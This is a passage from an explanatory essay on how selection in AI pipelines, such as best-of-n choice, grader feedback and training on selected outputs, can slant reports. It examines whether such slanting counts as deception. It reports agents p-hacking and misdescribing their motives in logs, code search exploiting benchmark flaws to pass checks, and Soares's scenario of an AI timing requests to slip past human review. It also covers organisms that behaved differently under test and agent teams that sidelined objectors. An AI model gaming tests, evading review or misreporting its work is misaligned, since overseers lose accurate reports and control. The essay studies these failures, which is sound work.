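All of these effects were false, but the individual analyses were mostly sound. Gunsilius and colleagues checked this by taking programs that GPT-6-Luna had written for another version of the trial, in which the job programme did raise employment, and running them on new data with no effects. Between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, close to the 5% expected by chance. The excess false positives came from choosing which analysis to report.

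Testing each of the 18 outcome measures once would give at least one significant result in about 60% of datasets if the measures were unrelated, and usually in fewer if they were related. The agents ran many more than 18 tests. By their own count, the median per dataset was between 312 and 378 for three of the four models.

The agent that ran the tests also chose among them and knew that the team wanted something compelling, so this isn't a clean test of selection among honest outputs. But nobody asked the agent to mislead, and a busy researcher might well make the same request. The wording of the request may explain why these agents did worse than the agents in the February study, who recognised a request for significant results as misconduct. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are more inclined to p-hack.

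### Measuring an agent's selection

An agent that has seen the results can be restarted with no memory of them, which isn't possible with a human researcher. Gunsilius and colleagues used this to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result.

They first had GPT-6-Luna find a compelling result on immigration and support for welfare, for a think tank that favours immigration. The agent tried six measures of support for welfare and chose the one with the "clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.012). In its log, it described trying the other measures as a check on breadth and denied that the results were driving its decisions.

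The researchers then drew random subsets of the countries in the data and applied the agent's chosen analysis to each. They sorted the subsets by whether the p-value was at least as low as the original, and gave each subset to a fresh copy of the agent. The copies chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 subsets where its p-value was at least that low, but in only 32 of 500 where it was higher. The two rates would have been about equal if the results had not affected the choice.

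These rates also allow a correction:

corrected p = p × P(chosen when the result is at least this strong) / P(chosen)

The agent chose the analysis 15.8% of the time when the result was at least this strong. Its overall rate of choosing the analysis was about 6.5%, since results that strong should be rare if there is no effect. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.012 × 15.8 / 6.5, or about 0.03. The finding remains significant, but the evidence is weaker than originally reported.

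In the simulated trials with no effects, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 reruns for each finding. But it can miss real effects. With fewer reruns, the corrected test detected a real 6.2-percentage-point rise in employment in about half of the datasets, while a test chosen in advance detected it in 79%. The method also assumes that agents behave similarly on the subsets and on the full data.

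The same model may select in one setting and not in another. Gunsilius and colleagues asked agents to reanalyse a classic study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs and report the most statistically compelling finding. GPT-6.1-Sol was about twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such increase, and it wrote in one report that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence." Sonnet sometimes recognised the study, but hiding the study's origin made almost no difference. However, Sonnet reported false effects in 74% of the simulated trials.

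Telling newer models what to believe seems to sway them less, but resisting a user's politics evidently doesn't stop a model from favouring striking results. When the researchers assigned political views to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found that immigration significantly reduced support for welfare, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found that it significantly increased that support. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view.

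In the simulated trials, three of the four models corrected nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, and GPT-6-Luna corrected 58%. But the agents never returned the corrected p-value as their main result, and the opening of the written report gave it for only 7% to 25% of the significant findings, depending on the model. A careful reader of the whole report might still discover the problem, but a second model that collected only the headline results from many such reports would pass on the false findings without the warnings.

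### A literature that was already selected

An automated research system also reproduces the selection in the papers it reads. Even a careful summary of the published antidepressant trials described earlier would omit the 23 unpublished ones.

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that each stage of the system can add to this bias. A search for evidence about a hypothesis tends to find papers that support it, partly because authors mention negative findings less often in titles and abstracts. A model may then make mixed evidence sound more consistent than it is. Finally, an evaluator that rewards confident and novel claims decides which hypotheses go on to the next round.

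Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that exercising self-control uses up a limited supply of it. Many early studies supported the theory, but a large replication across several laboratories found little evidence for it. A system that retrieved only the early studies could honestly propose ego depletion as a promising basis for new research.

Chauhan measures the bias in a field's papers as the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. If 92% of the hypotheses in psychology papers are reported as successful and 36% replicate, the gap is 56 percentage points. The 36% comes from a project that repeated 100 studies. A true hypothesis can fail to replicate by chance, so the gap between reported success and truth may be smaller.

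The claim that AI systems amplify the gap has less support. Chauhan estimates that searching, writing and evaluating together multiply the bias by about 2.2, but gets this figure by multiplying assumed factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, not by measuring a working system. Applied to psychology, it would give an impossible gap of more than 100 percentage points, so Chauhan treats the result as a rough index.

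An automated system could also reduce the bias it inherits by looking beyond journals. For example, it could search regulators' files on far more drugs than a small team of researchers could. Neither people nor AI systems can recover failed studies this way in fields that keep no record of them.

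## What happens when selected outputs are fed back to the models?

Most of the pipelines described so far deliver the selected output, discard the other candidates and start over on the next request. If a model leaves the warning out of 20% of its drafts of the manager's report this week, it will do the same next week, whatever the evaluator chose. The effects of selection accumulate when the selected outputs influence what the model writes next.

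Cumulative selection can shift the slant from the evaluator's choices to the model's own drafts. Suppose the evaluator picks one of two drafts, always choosing one without the warning if it can. In each round, a developer trains the model on the selected drafts until its new drafts omit the warning as often as those did. If 20% of drafts omit the warning at first, that share rises to 36%, 59%, 83% and 97% over four rounds. The developer could then remove the evaluator, and the manager would still almost never see the warning.

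Feeding selected outputs back to the model can also lead to outputs that it would otherwise almost never produce. Suppose a report would completely mislead the manager only if it combined five harmless choices, such as opening with the finished features and moving the test log to an appendix. If each choice appears independently in one draft in a hundred, all five appear together in one draft in ten billion, so best-of-n is very unlikely to find them. But if each choice raises the score a little and later drafts keep it, a search that adds one choice at a time needs about 500 drafts.

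Selected outputs can influence later model calls in four ways. A model can revise a draft using the evaluator's comments, write variations on the best-scoring programs, imitate stored examples of past successes, or be trained on the selected outputs. Only training changes the model itself, since the other three change just its input.

### Revising a draft after comments

In a revision loop, such as Anthropic's rubric service, the model reads the grader's comments before it writes the next draft. Suppose the grader comments that the manager's report spends too long on unfinished work. The model shortens the passage about the four broken features, and the score rises. The grader repeats the comment about the shorter version, and the model cuts more. After a few rounds, the warning about those features is gone, although none of the comments included an instruction to remove it.

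*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied such a loop on essays, using models that are now old. One model wrote the essays under one prompt and graded them under another, and people scored the same essays by the same criteria. The researchers counted a significant divergence between the two sets of scores as reward hacking, a general term for raising a score without achieving what it is meant to measure. This definition does not depend on motive, so it covers both a writer that flatters the grader on purpose and one that merely follows the grader's advice. According to Zhou's summary, the model's scores became inflated.

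### Evolving programs

An evolutionary search keeps the best-scoring programs, asks a model for variations on them, scores those, and repeats. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used such a search to produce CUDA kernels, small programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. In February 2025 the company said that its search could make common machine-learning operations run 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard software library.

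Gareth Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts couldn't confirm the claimed speeds, and that Sakana then acknowledged a flaw in its evaluation code that had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologised, tightened the evaluation and promised a revised paper.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the search, which starts from a working kernel. In each round, the system shows language models up to five earlier kernels that passed the tests, ordered from slowest to fastest, and collects eight new ones. AI verifiers pick four of these to run on a real chip, and the system adds the results to an archive. After the last round, it delivers the best kernel in the archive.

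On 200 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark, this search achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When Lange and colleagues excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels had passed the benchmark's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Lange and colleagues attribute most of the original speed-up to the flaws, though the drop isn't an exact measure of the false gains because the excluded tasks may have included some real ones.

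These results don't show whether any model was trying to cheat, and a search can go wrong even if none was. A kernel that skips part of its work by mistake may run faster than a correct one. If the test misses the mistake, the search keeps the kernel and shows it to the models as an example to improve on. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case with no language model. GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolving its code, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The test checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the test.

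False gains become more common as a search goes on. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) let agents improve programs against public tests and measured the results on held-out ones. In 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the runs on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the public score improved and the held-out score didn't. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% at 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% at 100. These figures don't separate deliberate gaming from programs that happened to suit the public tests. Prompting the agents to criticise their own work cut the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some settings, but it had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and sometimes made matters worse.

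### Storing past successes

A pipeline with a memory saves an output that passed and puts it in the prompt when a similar request arrives. The model imitates it, the new output passes too, and the pipeline saves that one. If the manager's company stored the report on eleven working features as an example of good reporting, the next report might omit that project's problems even if the pipeline wrote only one draft. The prompt would include the selected report but not the eight drafts that contained a warning.

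Sakana's archive stores kernels from a search so that they can be shown to the models as examples later in the same search. Lange and colleagues found that showing the models the five fastest kernels in order tended to give steadier progress than showing ten random earlier ones. These examples can pass on faults as well as good techniques.

Outputs selected because of a flaw in the test can also stay in an archive after the flaw is fixed. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its kernels with Sakana's published archive of about 30,000. For each problem, the researchers had to review the fastest archived kernel labelled correct, reject it if it gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, and then move on to the next fastest.

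### Training on the winners

In the experiment on programs described earlier, Zhou selected among mistakes the model already made. In a separate experiment, Zhou trained a model on its own judgements to see whether the mistakes would change.

The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths questions and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. The model had to answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

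On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three training runs, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The final gap between the two was 73.5 points, close to the maximum of about 79 that the error rate allowed.

The writer and the judge began as the same model, so training might have made the judge more lenient. Zhou ruled this out by having the untrained judge score answers to a subset of 128 questions from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes were more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were also shorter on average, so the model hadn't just learned to pad them.

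Other judges, which had played no part in the training, found the new mistakes more convincing too.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |

These figures come from the mildest of the three runs. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead of winning the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by about three points and the gap barely changed, so the inflation came from what the training rewarded, not from training itself.

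The effect doesn't always appear. Zhou repeated the procedure five times with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, changing only the random seed. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, the pass rate fell by 5.5 and 1.2 points, which could be due to chance, and the judge became no more likely to accept wrong answers. Results also depended on how often the model was right. When Qwen models could reason before answering and got 76% to 88% of answers right, the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model was right 89% of the time, the judge remained slightly too harsh.

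In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so a large increase may start from a low base.

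### Organisms that looked harmless

Digital evolution, in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, provides the clearest evidence that cumulative selection can produce misleading behaviour without a mind. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to study how these programs cope with frequent mutations while preventing them from evolving to replicate faster. His system therefore paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

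Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They passed the test, then replicated quickly in the main environment. The organisms did not know that a test existed. Mutations arose by chance, the system deleted the fast replicators that kept replicating during the test, and those that happened to stop survived.

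Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but the organisms evolved to randomly perform or skip the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and those that passed could then replicate faster. An inspector could have found the original trick in an organism's code, because it was a reaction to particular inputs. With the later strategy, an organism could behave in the same random way everywhere and pass by luck, so its code needed no such reaction.

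The fix that finally worked was to track replication rates in each lineage in the main environment, and to eliminate any organism there as soon as it would have replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism could then no longer pass a separate test and replicate faster afterwards.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, an essay on AI safety, concludes that the deception lay less in the organisms than in their surroundings and the way Ofria oversaw them. This conclusion fits the organisms that passed by luck better than the ones that recognised the test inputs, because the code of the second group contained something specific to the test.

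### Harmless steps of thought

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that an AI that does think could also come to deceive people without having a deceptive thought. He imagines an AI that sends experiments to a biology laboratory run by people. The AI's developers have trained it to shut down any thought that leads towards deceiving its operators.

The AI notices that long instructions cause delays. The delays occur because people review the instructions, but the AI can't think about that, since thinking about review is a step towards evading it. It can still treat the delays as an obstacle. It has often solved hard problems by translating them into an abstract form, so it represents the laboratory as a network of points and connections and searches for a path to its goal. It finds that it should send the long instructions on a particular weekday, after about a dozen much smaller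 requests. In effect, the AI has worked out how to avoid careful review without ever thinking about review.

Each habit in the story is useful, and none is deceptive. Developers can't remove the habit of looking at a problem from another angle without making the AI much less capable. Soares's central claim is that deceiving the operators would help the AI reach its goals, and that this is a fact about the world, not a property of any particular thought. As an AI gets better at finding and using helpful facts, it will have more ways to exploit this one.

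Soares sees at least two solutions. Developers could build an AI with goals that deception really wouldn't serve. Or they could make sure that its habits of thought never combine to exploit the advantages of deception, which would require understanding its thinking far better than he believes most researchers expect.

Commenting on a draft, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center said that people who want honest AI mostly hope to train it to report its own internal workings faithfully, not just to penalise deceptive behaviour. Soares answered that he had met researchers at major laboratories who thought penalties might well be enough. He also expected honest reporting to run into a similar problem, because an AI may understand its own workings without caring about reporting them. Xu also asked why the AI would use something as elaborate as a network search instead of a more mundane workaround,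 which Soares granted was a fair question.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* accepts much of Soares's argument but suggests giving the AI the goal of not deceiving people. The AI in the story can understand that its plan would mislead the operators. If it cared about that, it could use the same intelligence to notice and prevent the deception. Giving an AI this goal would probably be very difficult, according to the essay.

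Soares calls his story fanciful, and it offers no way to estimate how likely such a failure is. The likelihood depends largely on how narrow the AI's aversion to deception is. An AI that checked whether every finished plan would mislead someone could reject the weekday plan, regardless of how it had arrived at that plan. Soares worries that an aversion trained on obvious cases won't carry over to a plan in an unfamiliar form.

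Selection in a pipeline doesn't require that kind of ingenuity, and a monitor that read each call for signs of deceptive thinking could find none.

### When a call stops being innocent

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives a simpler example, which it also calls deep deceptiveness. A system trained to be helpful gets better ratings when it tells people what they want to hear, so it learns to leave out unwelcome facts. Early in training, it omits them by accident and happens to score well. Later, it omits them because earlier omissions scored well. This training history explains the omissions, but the model may have learned only a style of writing, without any aim to mislead.

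A developer can start by examining drafts before any evaluator selects among them. If a model used to leave the warning out of 20% of its drafts and now leaves it out of 80%, the model's own writing has become slanted. The drafts may still be honest. Zhou's model wrote its convincing wrong answers without reasoning, and nothing in the results suggests that it knew the right answers and withheld them.

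If the model correctly predicts, when asked directly, that the release will slip, ignorance doesn't explain why its report omits this warning. The model could still be following a learned format. An aim to mislead becomes a more plausible explanation if the model includes the warning for readers who can check the test logs and omits it for those who can't. Even this evidence isn't conclusive, because Ofria's organisms also behaved differently under test, and they had no aims.

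A developer can't assume that a current model's errors are honest mistakes, even before the pipeline selects among its outputs. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that models now being evaluated may have had chances to learn reward-hacking strategies during training. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found explicit cases by both Codex and Claude Code. If an agent games a test and admits it in its report, it hasn't misled the reader, but its code isn't an honest mistake. A company that runs a single round of best-of-ten with a commercial model may therefore be choosing among drafts that selection during training has already slanted.

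## Is it deception if no model call meant to mislead?

Some definitions of deception require an intention to mislead. Philosophers developed these mostly with human deception in mind. Under them, a pipeline in which no model call was meant to mislead deceives only if someone, such as its operator, intends it to. Other definitions, which come mostly from work on animals, depend on what the misleading achieves. Under these, a pipeline can deceive without anyone intending it, though a slanted rubric alone may not be enough.

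### Intent and function

Philosophers traditionally define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that this definition excludes much of the deception in nature. For example, female fireflies of the genus Photuris copy the mating signals of another genus, Photinus, and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, even though the female presumably has no intentions about what the male believes.

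Most biologists who study animal deception therefore define it by the sender's benefit instead of its intention. In an influential version from 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms calls a signal deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender systematically gains from this at the receiver's expense. Requiring a gain separates deception from accident, because evolution or learning tends to repeat signals that help the sender by misleading others.

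Fallis and Lewis accept this idea but think that Skyrms got two details wrong, and both matter for pipelines. One is his definition of misleading, which includes any signal that makes a false possibility look more likely. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. The chance you assign to each remaining cup rises from a third to a half, so the wrong cup looks more likely even though you have only learned something true. Fallis and Lewis say that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. By that standard, the report on eleven working features misleads the manager if it raises their confidence in a release date that the team will miss. If their confidence doesn't change, the pipeline has only withheld information, which most philosophers don't count as deception.

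It also matters what counts as a gain. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. Fallis and Lewis construct a game in which the sender earns 4 points from a misleading signal, 0 if the receiver is fully informed, and 12 from an uninformative signal that misleads nobody. The misleading signal is profitable by Skyrms's measure, but the profit doesn't explain why the sender uses it, and evolution would make the signal rarer. Similarly, a software vendor might earn more from cheerful reports than from frank ones, but this wouldn't prove that the reports are cheerful because of the earnings.

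Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, drop the benefit condition because people tell white lies that help the listener and leave the teller worse off. They call a thing deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation or to stop someone from acquiring a piece of information, and it does so. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. A designer's intention can also give a thing its function, so the definition covers human liars as well as fireflies.

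Their example of the tufted capuchin monkey shows how this separates deception from error. Low-ranking capuchins sometimes give a predator alarm when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys and leaves more food for the caller. A capuchin that mistakes something harmless for a predator gives the same call and misleads the group just as badly. But it isn't deceiving anyone, since such calls exist because of the many occasions when there was a predator.

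The debate is still open. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects that functional definitions, especially Skyrms's, count some perfectly cooperative communication as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis had to accept that, by their standard, a firefly's mimicry is not deceptive once it is established, because the flash then correctly indicates to a male that either a mate or a mimic is nearby. Their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, offers a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead.

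AI researchers have mostly chosen functional definitions of deception. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. The definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals, and the paper's examples include the digital organisms that stopped replicating during Charles Ofria's test.

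Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, set three conditions for deception. The receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's own, acts reasonably on it, and through that action gives the sender an actual or potential benefit. These conditions don't mention intent, but they do refer to the sender's belief, and it isn't obvious what would count as a pipeline's belief.

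### Four ways to pick the same report

Suppose four selectors each choose one of the ten drafts about the software release. The first picks at random. The second is a judge that tries to pick the most accurate draft and sometimes gets it wrong. The third applies the rubric that gives points for progress. The fourth is an operator who reads all ten and sends the rosiest, so that the manager will think the release is on schedule.

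| Selector | Traditional definition | Park and colleagues | Artiga and Paternotte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Not deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| Rewards accuracy but errs | Not deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| Rewards good news | Not deception | Probably deception | Deception only if misleading readers helps to keep it in use |
| Operator picks the rosiest | Deception | Deception | Deception |

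The random selector sends a report without the warning two times in ten, by accident. The accuracy judge resembles the mistaken capuchin, because developers use such a judge for the times when it is right. Its mistakes may still tend in one direction. For example, the winning estimate among the sixteen cost-cutting proposals was too high on average, although the pipeline was meant to find the largest true saving. An error can therefore be systematic without serving a purpose, and such an error is not deception under functional definitions, which require both.

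The operator deceives the manager by every definition, even though the writers are still innocent and the chosen draft may contain only true sentences. This deception wouldn't be a lie, because under the standard definition in *Lying and Deception*, a liar says something they believe to be false.

The definitions disagree about the rubric that rewards good news. Under the traditional definition, it isn't deception, because nobody intended the manager to believe anything false. On a broad reading of Park and colleagues' definition, it is, because the false beliefs are systematic and the pipeline selects for high scores instead of truth. But they also say that the false belief must be a means to the outcome, and here it seems to be a side effect. The draft about eleven features wins because of its content, and would get the same score if the manager already knew about the other four features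 or never opened the report.

This changes if readers' reactions influence the selection. Suppose the company tries several rubrics and keeps the one whose reports managers rate highest. If managers give high ratings to reports that have wrongly reassured them, the managers' false beliefs help explain why the company still uses that rubric. The rubric then has the function of misleading in Artiga and Paternotte's sense, even if nobody in the company has noticed.

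A reward model trained on people's ratings could become slanted in the same way if the raters approved of answers that had fooled them. So we should ask whether anyone's false belief ever affected what a pipeline selects. This is less likely if a developer wrote the rubric once and never revised it than if they tuned it for months on customer satisfaction.

### When the selector is a coin flip

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested a random selector on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model a twenty-line equipment log, asked it yes-or-no questions, such as whether the log recorded more than five warnings, and measured how strongly it preferred each answer. The selector, which was outside the model, then returned one of the two answers. It had no access to the truth or the reader and did not benefit from misleading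 the reader.

The selector returned the false answer about 53% of the time, although the models preferred the true answer in most cases. A coin flip between a true and a false answer is wrong about half the time whatever a model prefers, so the figure is not evidence about the models. But someone who saw only the transcripts might have concluded the models were lying.

Shkolnikov calls this mistake "selection misattribution", which means treating an output as evidence of what the model preferred when some other step chose it. The paper mainly studies the random sampling that language models use to pick each word. Normal sampling could produce the false answer in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, but in those cases about one in five sampled answers was false. A pipeline's evaluator is also outside the model, so the same caution applies.

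The paper describes three related mistakes. Deferred commitment means taking a model's later report of a choice as proof that it made the choice earlier. Utility misattribution means treating a preference for a false answer as deceit without checking whether the advantage of misleading someone contributed to it. Emergence misattribution means crediting the model with a deceptive strategy that came from its prompt or its training.

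A selector that picks whatever looks right is a harder case than a coin. The coin is as likely to leave out a real delay as to add a false one, and it doesn't tend to pick falsehoods that people will believe. The selector will favour the wrong answers that look most convincing, and these are likely to convince the reader too. The pipeline then delivers an answer because of the same quality that misleads the reader.

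Shkolnikov's checks for deceit in a model give mixed results for the rubric that rewards good news. One check is whether the falsehoods occur mainly where they bring an advantage. In a simulated stock-trading task, a model that has traded on inside information can protect its gains by denying it, but a model that hasn't done so gains nothing by falsely confessing. The rubric resembles a deceiver in this respect, because it favours drafts that hide a delay and never those that invent one.

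Another check is whether the preference depends on what the recipient already knows. When Amy, the fictional manager in the trading task, didn't know about the inside tip, Gemma's preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. For Gemma and Qwen respectively, the differences were 59 and 25 points on positively worded questions, but 8 and 1 on negatively worded ones. The rubric doesn't resemble a deceiver in this respect, because a draft's score doesn't depend on what the manager knows.

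### Objections

"Ordinary error" is a poor description of reports that lean the same way every week. Chen and colleagues suggest three signs that distinguish deception from error without reference to intent: the false signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. If a high score counts as useful, the rubric almost guarantees the first two signs, and researchers could test for the third by questioning readers.

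But the objection is right that one-sided errors don't prove deception. Flyvbjerg inferred deception from such errors in cost forecasts, though selection among honest forecasts can also produce cost overruns.

Another objection is that the intent belongs to whoever designed or runs the system. An operator who picks the rosiest draft does intend to mislead, and Shkolnikov's definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside the system. But a developer who wanted informative reports and wrote a careless rubric had no such intent. In that case, an investigator who assumed the designer was guilty would waste time looking for a motive when the fault was in the scoring.

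If somebody points out the slant and the developer keeps the rubric because managers like the reports, the developer is knowingly letting the pipeline mislead those managers. The developer can no longer call this an accident, though philosophers could argue about whether it amounts to intending to mislead.

The judge might instead be what intends to mislead. It is often a language model, so it can have aims if a writer can. But the slant doesn't depend on the judge's aims. In the example of the company with twenty projects, the evaluator gave one point for each working feature. A few lines of code could do that, and the head office would still get a false picture. A developer can test whether a real judge's intentions are necessary for the slant by replacing the judge with a similarly simple rule. If the slant remains, they weren't necessary, though the judge may still have had some.

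A more direct test is to tell the judge in some runs that the reader already knows about the missing features. If the judge favours the incomplete report only when the reader doesn't know, the opportunity to mislead seems to affect its choice.

The most general objection is that a system without beliefs can't deceive anyone. Park and colleagues reply that such a system can still regularly cause false beliefs, and that this is what creates the risk. They argue that even if language models only play roles, or only predict the next word, people still need to distinguish outputs that leave readers with true beliefs from those that leave them with false ones. They also think some AI systems may have beliefs, on the theory that a belief is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour.

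Shkolnikov considers their definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system produced a given output. The definition is enough for a manager deciding whether to trust the weekly report, but a developer deciding whether to retrain the writer or rewrite the rubric needs to know the cause.

In a sense, the pipeline also had the information it failed to pass on, unlike a single mistaken model, because eight of the ten drafts contained the warning. This is perhaps the nearest thing a pipeline has to the sender's belief in Chen and colleagues' definition, but it isn't very near, because no part of the pipeline counted the eight drafts or drew any conclusion from them.

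### Telling selection from a model that means to mislead

Suppose a company finds that 89% of its weekly reports omit the warning about the release. The evaluator may be choosing the few honest drafts that happen to leave it out, or the model may be leaving it out on purpose. Several tests can help separate these explanations, but most measure how much selection contributes to the omissions, not what the model intended.

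The easiest test is to read the discarded drafts. If most of them contain the warning, the evaluator's selection removed it. If hardly any do, the slant comes from the drafting, and a different evaluator would have had few drafts with the warning to choose from. But the discarded drafts can't show that the model left the warning out of the winning draft by chance, because a model that deliberately left it out of two drafts in ten would produce the same record.

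The experiment on readers' beliefs suggested earlier gives some readers a random draft and others the selected one. Both groups' reports come from the same writers and prompts, so comparing the groups isolates the effect of selection. If their beliefs don't differ in a large enough test, selection isn't the problem, even if the rubric looks suspicious. Any slant in the random group comes from the drafts, and this test can't show whether those drafts were honest.

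Varying n, the number of drafts, shows how the slant builds up. In the earlier example, where 20% of drafts omit the warning, the share of delivered reports without it rises from 20% with one draft to 89% with ten. If the model instead omitted the warning from 89% of its drafts, the share would already be 89% with one draft. The writers need to be unaware of how many drafts are being generated, since knowing might change what they write. A rising share is good evidence of selection, but it would rise in the same way if the original 20% of omissions were deliberate.

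Giving the same drafts to a different evaluator can show where the slant comes from. If a rubric that gives points for open problems leads to gloomy reports, the cheerfulness came from the old rubric. If several evaluators all choose cheerful reports, the writer isn't necessarily the source, because the evaluators may share a preference.

One round of best-of-n selection can make a kind of output at most n times as likely, so a larger increase must have another cause as well. Suppose invented test results appear in 0.1% of single calls but 5% of best-of-ten deliveries. Selection alone could raise the rate to at most 1%. The writers may also be getting feedback, for example, or behaving differently inside the pipeline.

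This test needs a good estimate of how often single calls with the same prompts invent results. If 1,000 calls contain no invented results, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, and selecting the best of ten outputs could raise that to 3%. A rate below the limit doesn't rule out deliberate deception, since a model that misleads on purpose can do so rarely.

None of these tests detects an intention. It would come closer to check whether the writer omits the warning only for readers who couldn't discover the delay themselves. In Shkolnikov's trading task, concealment did depend on what the recipient knew, but that doesn't show where the tendency came from. Giving the models an explicit tactic of concealment, in addition to a motive for it, raised Gemma's preference for concealing by 48 points and Qwen's by 24. Even without the tactic, the models could have learned concealment from their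 training data.

Asking the model why it left something out is much less reliable. Shkolnikov told the two models to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. Once a randomly sampled answer was in the conversation, they stuck to it in about 99% of cases and gave explanations consistent with it. A model asked about a missing warning could likewise give a plausible reason that had no influence on how it wrote the report.

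The tests work best when the contrast is clear. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooperative pipeline in which one agent has information that the others lack, and omits or distorts it to improve its own payoff. Later agents then act on the false report. The distortion is in that agent's own output, so it would appear even if the pipeline produced only one candidate and had no evaluator.

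### A team that stops emailing the objectors

Real systems are harder to diagnose, because selection is rarely the only difference between them and a single model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks asked for business proposals in scenarios based on actions US federal agencies had taken against companies, and the other two involved writing software. Averaged across the tasks, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. For the proposals, the ethics score measured how well the advice fitted the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude.

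In a summary of the work, Shen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a bank wants to make more money from consumer loans. The most profitable loans are those made at higher rates to people with poor credit. A single agent refused to target those customers and proposed programmes to improve customers' financial health. A team of agents proposed identifying customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically, along with a compliance plan to minimise attention from regulators.

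Selection seems to be part of the explanation. When some agents refused to take part or raised ethical concerns, others stopped emailing them and passed work only to agents that cooperated, so the agent that wrote the final proposal was less likely to see the objections. The client would read a confident proposal with no sign that some agents had opposed it, much as the manager never saw the eight warnings.

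Shen and colleagues also found other causes, which can prevent an objection from being raised and so leave nothing to filter out. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and an agent that only had to project revenues or search the web tended not to consider ethics at all. In the software tasks, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without looking further.

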